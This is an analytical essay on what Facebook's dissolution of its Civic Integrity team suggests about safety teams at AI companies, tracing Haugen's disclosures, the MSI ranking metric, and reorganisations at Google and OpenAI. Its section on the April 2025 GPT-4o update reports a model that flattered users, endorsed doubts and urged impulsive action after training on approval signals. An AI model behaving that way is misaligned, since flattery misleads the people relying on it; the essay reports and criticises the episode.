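# Lessons from Facebook's Civic Integrity Team for Safety Teams at AI Companies

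## Facebook's Civic Integrity team and the pattern commentators drew from it

Facebook's Civic Integrity team worked on elections and on political harm done through the company's products. Facebook (now Meta) broke up the team in December 2020, a month after the US presidential election. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team, later copied thousands of pages of internal documents and became a whistleblower (a current or former employee who discloses wrongdoing or danger to an authority or the public).

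Commentators have since compared her story with Google's firing of the leaders of its AI ethics team and a run of departures from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They use the comparison to explain what happens to safety teams, the teams inside AI companies whose main task is to study or reduce the risks of their AI systems. They conclude that growth and safety conflict inside a company, that executives can easily dissolve an internal safety team, and that staff therefore need legal protection to speak. Civic Integrity was an integrity team, the kind that finds and reduces harm done through a platform. Integrity teams are the social media counterpart of safety teams. How well the comparison holds depends first on what happened at Facebook, and the people who were there disagree about that.

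### What the team did

Facebook built up the team after the 2016 US election. In *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022), Haugen recalled that within days of the vote, people were pointing to operations in Macedonia that spread false political stories for money. Haugen, whose background was in ranking systems, had noticed a related problem from outside the company. When a user liked a post about the election, Facebook suggested more posts, apparently picked for the reactions they drew, and these might include one claiming that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump. Facebook had also failed to stop a Russian disinformation campaign. According to VICE News' *Facebook Whistleblower Says Company Chooses 'Profits Over Safety' All The Time*, the company expected intense scrutiny in 2020, and Civic Integrity was responsible for keeping bad actors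 from exploiting the platform.

Facebook may have had a more self-interested reason for the spending. In *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen told the congressional committee investigating the January 6 attack on the US Capitol that she had once heard in a meeting that Civic Integrity's money came out of the antitrust budget. The reasoning was that a second botched election might lead the government to break up the company. She admitted she had no document to support this. If her account is true, part of the reason for funding the team no longer applied after election day.

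The same interview is the best public description of the team's daily work. One group built software to detect accounts that were secretly acting together. Others trained classifiers to detect hate speech and voter suppression, or employed linguists to label posts in languages that the rest of the company could not read. Haugen's project began after October 2019, when the company found a Russian operation sending tailored falsehoods to police officers, environmentalists, gay activists and Black activists. Messages aimed so narrowly never go viral, so a system that detects viral posts misses them. Her team sorted users into unlabelled clusters by the groups and pages they followed, which let staff see whether a falsehood was concentrated in one part of the population. After she left the project, colleagues found that most voter suppression posts in US groups over two months came from groups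 associated with just two clusters.

In February 2020, after the Iowa caucuses, Facebook added staff to the part of Civic Integrity that built tools for its war rooms, the temporary crisis centres it opened around elections and other dangerous events. The team also held weekly reviews of planned changes. Haugen recalled that at one review, staff discussed a known weakness that let people re-create a banned group with the same name, the same administrators and a clean record. She said they judged aggressive action infeasible because it would slightly slow the growth of new groups.

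An oath set Civic Integrity apart from Facebook's other integrity teams. Members informally vowed to "serve the people's interest first, not Facebook's," former employees told Time for *How Facebook Forced a Reckoning by Shutting Down the Team* (2021). The oath also charged them to understand Facebook's effect on the world, keep people safe and defuse angry polarisation. Samidh Chakrabarti, the team's leader, regularly cited it as the guide to their work. Time asked whether Facebook's executives held the same values, including putting the public first. A spokesperson answered that everyone at the company was committed to understanding its impact, keeping people safe and reducing polarisation, which are the oath's other three aims, but did not address whose interest comes first.

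### The break-up

The Information, a technology news site, first reported from internal memos that Facebook was moving the team's roughly 300 people into a larger organisation called Central Integrity, under vice president Guy Rosen. Chakrabarti was on leave and expected to look for a new role afterwards.

Many former members saw the reorganization as punishment for the team's priorities. Time reported that they believed Facebook no longer wanted to concentrate power in a group that put people ahead of profits. Former employees quoted by Nieman Lab said management had grown tired of the team's criticisms. But Rosen told Time, "We did not disband Civic Integrity." He said the company had integrated it into a larger team so that methods pioneered for elections could be used in other areas, such as health, and that the work continued.

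Part of this quarrel is about a word. Dissolution, as the term is used here, is the end of a team as a unit with its own name and head, whatever happens to its staff, and Facebook plainly did dissolve Civic Integrity. But it did so by merging, which means that the staff and their tasks moved into other teams, so Rosen could truthfully say that the work went on. (How much of it went on is another matter: by the midterm elections of 2022, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*, only about 60 people at the company worked primarily on elections.)

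People still disagree about why Facebook broke up the team and whether the break-up reduced its power. The former members have the better evidence on power. One of them told Time that many people left and that the surviving teams had "significantly less power to implement change." Haugen got a new boss straight after the break-up, and she told Horwitz that she spent months re-establishing her credibility in an unfamiliar part of the company. A merger can weaken a team in this way even when nobody intends it. There is much less evidence about motive. Managers do sometimes merge a team to spread what it has learned, but managers who were tired of its criticism would have described the merger the same way. No memo made public so far shows which motive Facebook's managers had.

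### Why Haugen went outside, and what she disclosed

Haugen dates her decision to the day of the break-up, when she contacted Jeff Horwitz, a technology reporter at the Wall Street Journal who, as she acknowledged in their 2022 conversation, had approached her first. The reason she gave him came from the study of how organisations change. She argued that individuals find it hard to change, and that institutions have so much inertia that they hardly move unless their leaders choose a vanguard, point to it and protect it, so that everyone else can see where the company is going and that it is safe to follow. Civic Integrity had been Facebook's vanguard. Once the leaders dissolved it, she concluded that no amount of effort from inside would be enough and that "we need help from outside."

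In Haugen's view, the merger would have done the damage even if all 300 people had kept their jobs, because of the signal it sent to the rest of the company. She gave this explanation two years later, but it agrees with her 2021 remarks to 60 Minutes, reported by Fortune (2021), that she stopped trusting Facebook to invest what safety required when it broke up the team. The break-up was not her only reason for coming forward. She told Horwitz that the issue that made her do so was the danger to people in poorer countries where Facebook more or less is the internet and where users got the least protection.

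She stayed for another five months, working on counter-espionage. She chose to leave after learning that company rules did not allow her to work from Puerto Rico, where she had moved. In her last weeks, while Horwitz was asking her questions, she searched the internal employee forum and photographed what she found. Much of it had nothing to do with her job, but any employee could open it. She left in May 2021 and gave copies to the Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator that oversees what companies tell investors. The Journal began publishing in September.

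The documents were largely Facebook's own research. According to Time, one internal study found that Instagram made 32% of teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Others found that a 2018 change to how posts were ranked had rewarded divisive material, and that nearly all of the safety budget went to content in English. In one study, which the January 6 committee later examined, a Facebook researcher opened an account for an invented conservative user, "Carol," and followed the platform's recommendations, which within a week included QAnon, a conspiracy movement.

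Haugen revealed her identity on 3 October 2021 and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. In testimony quoted in WBUR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer* (2023), she said Facebook had repeatedly met conflicts "between its own profits and our safety" and had consistently resolved them in favour of profit. She also accused the company of misleading the public about what its research had found on children, extremism and how well its AI systems worked. The documents are strong evidence of what Facebook's researchers knew but weaker evidence of why executives decided as they did, since Haugen was seldom present for those decisions and, in her interview with the committee, often described her answers as guesses.

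### Did the break-up weaken Facebook's response on 6 January?

Five weeks after the break-up, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his defeat. Some had organised on Facebook. In a post quoted in KTVZ's *Facebook whistleblower to talk to January 6 committee*, Adam Schiff, a member of the House committee, wrote that Haugen partly blamed the attack on two of Facebook's decisions: closing the Civic Integrity team and switching off its tools against election misinformation. Shutting down the team and turning off the tools are separate charges that need different evidence.

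The charge about the tools concerns Facebook's "break glass" measures, which were emergency restrictions for the election period. Facebook responded in a memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, written just before the 60 Minutes broadcast. It argued that the measures were blunt. One of them limited the spread of any live video that software judged to be about the election, which also restricted a lot of innocent material. It said it rolled the measures back only when its data indicated a return to normal, kept some until February 2021 and made others permanent, such as no longer recommending political groups. It held the attackers and those who had encouraged them responsible for the attack.

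One of Haugen's own documents lends this some support. On 10 December 2020, staff noted that election and protest groups had died down and that a limit on mass invitations was now mostly catching sales groups and holiday parties. Haugen replied to the committee that the limit covered only people whom a user had befriended in the previous three days, so it would have missed an organiser who had gathered contacts in November. So Facebook may well have followed its data, but the data may have been too narrow.

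The memo does not mention Civic Integrity, so it has no bearing on the charge about the team. The main source for that charge is a former member who told Time anonymously that "Facebook did take its eye off the ball in dissolving the team." Haugen added that Chakrabarti used to decide when to open a crisis centre, and that she did not know who decided after the break-up. Notes by the crisis staff record that a centre was running from 4 January with more than 70 measures prepared, but they also joke about "an unexpected 3 weeks." Haugen inferred from this that nobody had been watching in late December, which goes further than the notes do. The centre also covered the Georgia runoff elections of 5 January, so its starting date is little evidence of who foresaw trouble at the Capitol. Fortune (2022) also describes engineers, disinformation experts and executives struggling unsuccessfully against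 false claims of election fraud for weeks before the attack.

Some of the failures also began before the break-up, so it cannot explain them. Two days after the election, Facebook banned the main Stop the Steal group, which spread the claim that Trump had won. An internal table from about 12 November, when Civic Integrity was still intact, listed active groups with the same name. In a March 2021 review, staff blamed their method: they had looked for individual violations and missed the network, and they had hardly any policy for harm coordinated by real people under their real names. The committee's own staff stressed politics. In a draft quoted by Media Matters, they wrote that the scale of Republican anger "paralyzed decisionmakers at Twitter and Facebook." Since they found the same paralysis at Twitter, the loss of one team at Facebook cannot fully explain the failures.

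The former member's testimony makes it plausible that the break-up slowed Facebook down, but it includes no example of a decision that an intact team would have made differently. Facebook's memo shows that the company had emergency measures and reasons for relaxing them, but it cannot show that the reorganised teams were as able as the original team to notice when those reasons no longer applied.

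### Newton's pattern

The step from this one case to a general rule came most explicitly from Casey Newton, a journalist who covers technology companies. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter, which asked that AI company staff be free to voice concerns about risk. Newton responded the same day in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) with a sequence that he said he had watched "a few times now":

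1. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards into its products.
2. For a while it gives their work priority.
3. Executives lose enthusiasm, commercial incentives take over and the money gradually dries up.
4. Some of the staff speak out, to a reporter or in an open letter.
5. The company reorganises the team out of existence.
6. It announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility.

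Newton wrote that this had happened at Meta, Google and Twitter, and had now reached the AI industry at OpenAI. For Google, he cited the firing of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he called a slightly different version. For Meta, he named Haugen. He did not mention Civic Integrity, so this report compares his steps with that team's history using the record.

Not everyone who compares AI companies with Facebook blames incentives. Katie Harbath, who led Facebook's government and politics unit, told Hendrix (2026), in *Katie Harbath on the 'Collision' of Tech and Democracy*, that people in AI are making decisions on the best information they have without knowing how their choices will look years later. On her account, things can go wrong even when everyone means well, whereas Newton's sequence depends on executives changing their priorities.

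Civic Integrity fits the first two steps of Newton's pattern well. The third is doubtful, because the team had about 300 people until the election and then ended abruptly, with no sign of a gradual loss of funds. The sixth fits loosely. Rosen handed the work to one central team, though the spokesperson's statement that "everyone at Facebook" shared the team's aims is close to Newton's wording. The clearest mismatch is in the order of the fourth and fifth steps. In Newton's pattern, staff speak out and the company responds by removing the team, but Haugen contacted Horwitz because the team was already gone. Newton's order holds for Civic Integrity only if speaking out includes criticism inside the company, and former employees said there had been enough of that to tire management.

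## Why growth and safety conflict inside a company

Newton's sequence depends on its third step, in which executives lose enthusiasm for safety and commercial incentives take over. He does not explain why this should happen at one company after another, but the reasoning can be reconstructed as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some safety measures cost growth.
2. The people who decide on those measures answer for growth.
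3. The outside pressure that made safety valuable to the company fades.
4. So a safety team loses influence over time.

The argument can hold even if every executive means well, because it rests on what the company rewards. Companies reward increases in a growth metric, a number such as daily users or time spent that they try to raise and use to judge product changes. In 2018 Facebook adopted a new growth metric called meaningful social interactions (MSI), and Haugen's documents include a record of its chief executive weighing a safety proposal against MSI.

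### A metric meant to make Facebook healthier

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to getting them to interact more with friends and family. He cited research that passively consuming media was worse for people's well-being than interacting with one another. He presented the change as a sacrifice because he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a less public motive, found in Facebook's internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

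Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) metric gave a post one point for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. Multipliers then adjusted the score depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before the multipliers, a post that set off a quarrel with ten long comments would earn 300 points, three times as many as a post with 100 likes. Facebook arranged each user's News Feed to produce as many of these points as possible.

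The change worked by the company's own measures. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, and in tests in August 2018 the change mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had dropped. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were the ones that spread. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, so he had an interest in the matter, but Facebook's researchers heard much the same in Poland. One political party's social media team there estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80% because of the new algorithm.

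Facebook introduced its Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) metric at least partly to protect users. It became a safety problem because it gave points for comments and reshares, which were a poor measure of well-being, and because the people who would have had to fix it were by then responsible for raising the score.

### The decision of April 2020

Facebook's data scientists traced much of the damage to reshares. In April 2019 one of them proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares," posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. Colleagues later singled out a part of the ranking formula called downstream MSI, which moved a post up a user's feed if the software predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, weakening this part of the formula for civic and health posts helped reduce the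 spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

The disagreement was about whether to extend the limit. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, briefed Zuckerberg on several proposals, including one to extend it beyond civic and health posts and beyond the few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where Facebook was already making changes. The existing limit left large gaps in countries at risk of violence because the software missed many civic posts there, according to an undated internal Facebook note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*. After the briefing, Stepanov told colleagues that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." He was open to testing the idea, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

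Haugen later told a Senate subcommittee that Zuckerberg "chose to not remove downstream MSI in April of 2020," as Good Morning America reported. This fairly describes the wider proposal but omits the limit on civic and health posts, which Facebook had adopted. Hagey and Horwitz do not say how much false content the extension would have stopped or how many points it would have taken off the growth metric, so outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was close. The memo is still good evidence for the first two premises. Staff expected the measure might reduce growth, and the chief executive made its launch conditional on how much it would lower the growth metric.

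Growth does not explain every refusal, though. Time's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation* describes another proposal that integrity staff put to Zuckerberg that April, probably at the same meeting. They wanted to reduce the reach of pages that built large audiences by reposting content that had already gone viral. Such pages accounted for 19% of page views but 64% of views of misinformation on pages. The staff told him the change would not reduce how often users logged in or how many likes they gave, but after hearing his feedback they dropped the work in favour of projects with a "clearer integrity impact." He approved several of their other ideas. Some researchers thought the plan might lower MSI, but Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that early results had shown no significant effect and that researchers were free to continue. A chief executive could reasonably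 have turned down the plan because of those results.

A later experiment suggests that limiting reshares does reduce engagement. Around the 2020 election, researchers removed most reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. According to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a summary from a research centre at the University of North Carolina, those users clicked and reacted less overall and saw much less political news. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes the leaders of the research as saying that the change reduced what participants knew about the news and "did not significantly affect political polarization." These findings give some support to executives who had resisted such limits. But the experiment changed only some users' feeds, while publishers and parties went on writing for everyone else. It therefore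 could not measure the effect that the Polish party described, in which the ranking system changes what people post.

Facebook denies that it put growth first. *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users* (Ortutay, 2021) quotes Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, telling the Associated Press that "we have not prioritized engagement over safety," and reports that the company pointed to $13 billion of spending and more than 40,000 people working on safety. That spending is compatible with Stepanov's memo, since a company can spend heavily on safety and still refuse the measures that lower its main metric. A better objection to the second premise, also in Ortutay's report, is that Zuckerberg held most of the voting shares and controlled the board, so nobody could dismiss him for missing a target. He had made his product managers accountable for growth, and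 he could have given them different goals.

### Whether outside pressure fades

The third premise is the least secure. Eli Pariser, who spoke to Facebook officials about polarisation, remembered a sincere "soul-searching period after 2016." In The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), he said this began to change after March 2018, when Facebook was in trouble over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained its users' data. But that scandal increased the outside pressure on the company, so if his dating is right, the soul-searching faded when, under the premise, it should have grown. Some of the pressure also worked against safety. In June 2018 senior Republicans met Facebook executives to complain about the new ranking system, which Brad Parscale, Trump's digital strategist in 2016, saw as a cover for reducing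 the spread of conservative videos.

The period after the 2020 election is better evidence that growth and safety conflict. Facebook broke up Civic Integrity within a month, and by the 2022 midterms it had far fewer people working on elections. But the danger also falls after an election, so some cuts would have made sense even at a company that cared only about safety.

In August 2021, after months of criticism over the attack on the Capitol, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. This was close to what Stepanov's team had been asking for. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The influence of safety proposals at Facebook therefore rose and fell with events,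 but Facebook had already disbanded the Civic Integrity team during the low point after the election.

### Computing power at OpenAI

Safety work at an AI company can slow growth even when it doesn't change a product, because safety experiments need the same scarce chips that train new models and serve customers. In July 2023 OpenAI formed Superalignment, its team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, and pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on this work over the next four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never come close to receiving that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

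OpenAI did not specify in its pledge how much the team would get in any one year, so a slow start was not in itself a breach. Repeated refusals are harder to excuse on those grounds. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month, as OpenAI was dissolving the team. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike's statement is consistent with Fortune's report, but some of Fortune's anonymous sources may have been his colleagues, so the two may not be fully independent.

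No memo like Stepanov's has emerged to show what OpenAI's leaders weighed against the team's requests, but the most likely candidate is competition with other AI companies. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently much cheaper model in January 2025, Altman said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that he would bring forward some of OpenAI's releases, Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, loosened its own safety policy in February 2026. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave competitive pressure as a reason. Zuckerberg chose MSI as Facebook's growth metric, but AI executives don't control when their rivals release models, so one who wants to put safety first may have less freedom to do so than Zuckerberg had.

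### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of a decision in which the company put user approval first. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains a model by scoring its responses with several reward signals and adjusting it to produce higher-scoring ones. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

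Staff then reviewed the model, and its scores on the standard test sets were generally good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who had the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, experienced model designers who talk to each new version before release, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in the release process, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

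OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a doubt nobody could quantify. It launched the update because users had responded well, and finished releasing it on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April staff had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." It later described the launch as "the wrong call" and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good.

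OpenAI does not compare this with Facebook, but the mechanism is much like that of MSI. In both cases a company treated an easily counted sign of approval as a measure of what was good for people, and its product became better at getting that sign. The OpenAI case does not fully support the argument that growth and safety conflict inside a company, however, because the doubtful testers were not a safety team and nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that anyone understood the danger and accepted it for the sake of growth.

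The episode is also evidence that safety can make a product better, which is an objection to the first premise. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it made the assistant worse as well as riskier. Facebook had made the same point about itself. In a training video about MSI, an employee said that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them," and in 2021 the company said that anyone who thought it profited at the expense of safety misunderstood its commercial interests. The argument is convincing where users notice the harm and can leave, but much weaker where the product harms other people, as with posts that incite violence against a minority, or where users enjoy what is bad for them, as the users in OpenAI's test apparently did.

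### Hitzig's warning about advertising

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models, resigned in February 2026, the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained why in a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.*, which the Indian newspaper DT Next republished. Her comparison with Facebook is about what advertising does to a company's promises, and she does not discuss the fate of a safety team.

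Hitzig recalled that Facebook once promised users would control their data and vote on changes to its policies. It later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, found that privacy changes Facebook had advertised as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig blamed an advertising model "that rewarded engagement above all else." She fears the same will happen at OpenAI, where the material is more intimate because people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, believing it had no ulterior agenda.

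According to Hitzig and Tech Brew (2026), OpenAI says that it will label the ads clearly and that they will not influence ChatGPT's answers. The ads appear below each answer, and the company's principles forbid it to optimise for engagement solely to earn more from advertising. OpenAI has also promised to keep ads away from sensitive topics, though NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how ChatGPT could reliably recognise such topics among billions of personal questions. Hitzig does not think ads are immoral, and she accepts that they can keep ChatGPT available to people who cannot pay. She expects the first ads to follow the rules but worries about later versions, because she thinks income from ads will give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules."

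Hitzig's evidence that this has already started is weak. She cites reports that OpenAI optimises for daily users, probably by making the model more flattering. OpenAI could answer that it does so for reasons other than advertising, which the word "solely" allows. Her point about incentives is stronger. When someone on a flat monthly subscription chats for an extra hour, OpenAI uses more computing power but earns nothing more. With ads, that hour would bring in money. Advertising would tie OpenAI's income to engagement much as it did at Facebook, where ads supplied nearly all of the $86 billion in revenue for 2020. To address this, Hitzig proposes, among other things, charging businesses more to subsidise free users, and giving independent experts and users' representatives binding authority over how the company uses conversations for advertising.

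### When AI companies stop at a cost

AI companies do not always put growth first. In August 2026, OpenAI halted some of its own work. Voss writes that it paused its largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two separate steps. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller runs to check the models' behaviour, and that hold was still in force on 18 August.

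OpenAI gave two main reasons: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach "Critical," a threshold for dangerous hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. It said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," and it estimated that monitoring its models now adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses. Under its earlier promise to Superalignment, leaders could turn down that team's requests one at a time while the rest of the company carried on as before. The new rules instead bar researchers from training or testing the most capable models with tools unless the monitoring is running, so cutting the monitoring would mean openly changing a rule.

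The pause is good evidence against the claim that growth always comes first, but it is a weak test of the whole argument because it came when outside pressure was at its height. Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed security incidents of their own, and members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Two weeks after OpenAI's statement, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some of its training too. If the third premise is right, companies will be cautious at such moments and relax later. OpenAI has since released Astra. A harder test will come if the new monitoring delays a release when Congress and the press are focused on something else.

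## Dissolving a safety team, merging it or firing its leaders

Newton's sequence ends with a company reorganising its safety team out of existence, but the cases that he and others cite did not all end that way. Commentators often treat four different events as one:

- Dissolution without replacement: the team ends and nobody takes over its tasks.
- Merging, as with Civic Integrity: the staff and their tasks move into other teams.
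- Firing the leaders: the team carries on under someone else.
- Gradual loss of staff: people resign one at a time, and the team may never formally end.

Of the companies Newton names, Twitter came closest to dissolving a team without replacing it. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it laid off nearly all of the team that studied bias in its algorithms. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) mentions that several companies dissolved or sharply cut their AI ethics and trust and safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. The events at Google and OpenAI are harder to classify.

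### Google and its Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Ethical AI, a research team at Google. In 2020 they and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models. They argued that ever larger models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from text on the web, and produce fluent writing that readers mistake for a sign of understanding. Google was building such models and already used one in its search engine.

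That November a Google vice president told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would work out a leaving date if Google would not meet her conditions. She also emailed a group of colleagues to complain about how the company treated women and minorities. In early December Google ended her employment immediately, saying it had accepted her resignation and brought the date forward because of the email. Gebru says that she had offered to discuss a date but had not resigned, and that Google fired her.

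Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. The complaint about timing may be fair, but missing references are normally a reason to revise a paper, and an academic conference accepted this one and published it in March 2021. Whether Gebru resigned or was fired, Google chose to lose the team's co-leader rather than meet her conditions about how it had reviewed her work.

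Mitchell's case is weaker evidence that Google was hostile to the research itself. She had used a script to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her out of her account in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

The team survived the loss of both its leaders within three months. The day before it fired Mitchell, Google put Ethical AI into a larger responsible AI group under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. In May 2021 she said that the company would double its number of researchers in the field to about 200. In 2024 Google moved its responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. Although Google planned to add researchers, their freedom to publish seems to have fallen. In December 2020 Reuters reported that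 Google had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics" and that a manager had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one such paper.

### Three teams at OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced that division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Preparedness assessed their dangers, and the third team was Superalignment. OpenAI therefore still had the other two safety teams when it closed Superalignment in May 2024.

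Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led Superalignment, resigned that week. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024), OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help meet its safety goals, which would make the change a merger. OpenAI put John Schulman, one of its founders, in charge of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, but he left in August.

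Many others left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that about 16 remained by that August. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. He had left in April, so he was not there to count the later departures, and his figures cover more than one team. He also said that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams that let them do similar work. Superalignment was therefore both merged into other teams and gradually depleted. This is worse than either alone, because a company can assign a team's tasks to other groups and still lose the people who knew how to do them.

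OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised executives on whether the company and the wider world were ready for AGI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, chose to leave. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that the team's economists would move under the new chief economist, the other members would be distributed among other teams, and some projects would go to Mission Alignment, a team Joshua Achiam was building. He wrote that no leading AI company was ready for AGI, but he did not accuse OpenAI of closing the team to silence it, and he encouraged people to work there. But when team member Rosie Campbell left, she told colleagues that she could not see where she could continue that kind of work inside the company.

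Mission Alignment lasted about 16 months. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist." A spokesperson told Ropek (*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, 2026) that this was a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. The spokesperson said the six or seven people were doing similar work, but could not say where.

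It is doubtful that Mission Alignment was a safety team. Ropek described it as OpenAI's unit for alignment, but used material from the company's alignment researchers, who seem to have been a different team. Data Phoenix, an AI news site, reported that Mission Alignment helped explain OpenAI's mission to staff and the public and checked that the company's operations were consistent with it. That work is quite different from studying the risks of AI systems, so giving the team's end the same weight as Superalignment's exaggerates the pattern. But Mission Alignment had been due to take over projects from AGI Readiness, and any it did take over had to move twice in 16 months. Achiam has since left OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

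### The argument over Preparedness

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo seen by WIRED that the demands on safety were increasing because the company was training and releasing models much faster.

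A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Engadget corrected its story, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), and now reports that the only change is that Dylan Scandinaro no longer heads the team. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) writes that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, but that both sides agree that biological, cyber and other risks have separate leaders.

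On the public record, this dispute is much the same as the one over Civic Integrity, when Guy Rosen said Facebook had not disbanded the team. If dissolving a team means ending a unit with its own name and head, Preparedness is a borderline case. OpenAI still uses the name, but the only overall leader named in its statement is Saachi Jain, who heads safety as a whole. Constantin worries that no single team now has the whole picture.

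### Should safety have its own team?

When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted that Google and Meta had also spread out the work of similar teams. The companies all said safety should be part of everything they do rather than kept in a silo. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions.

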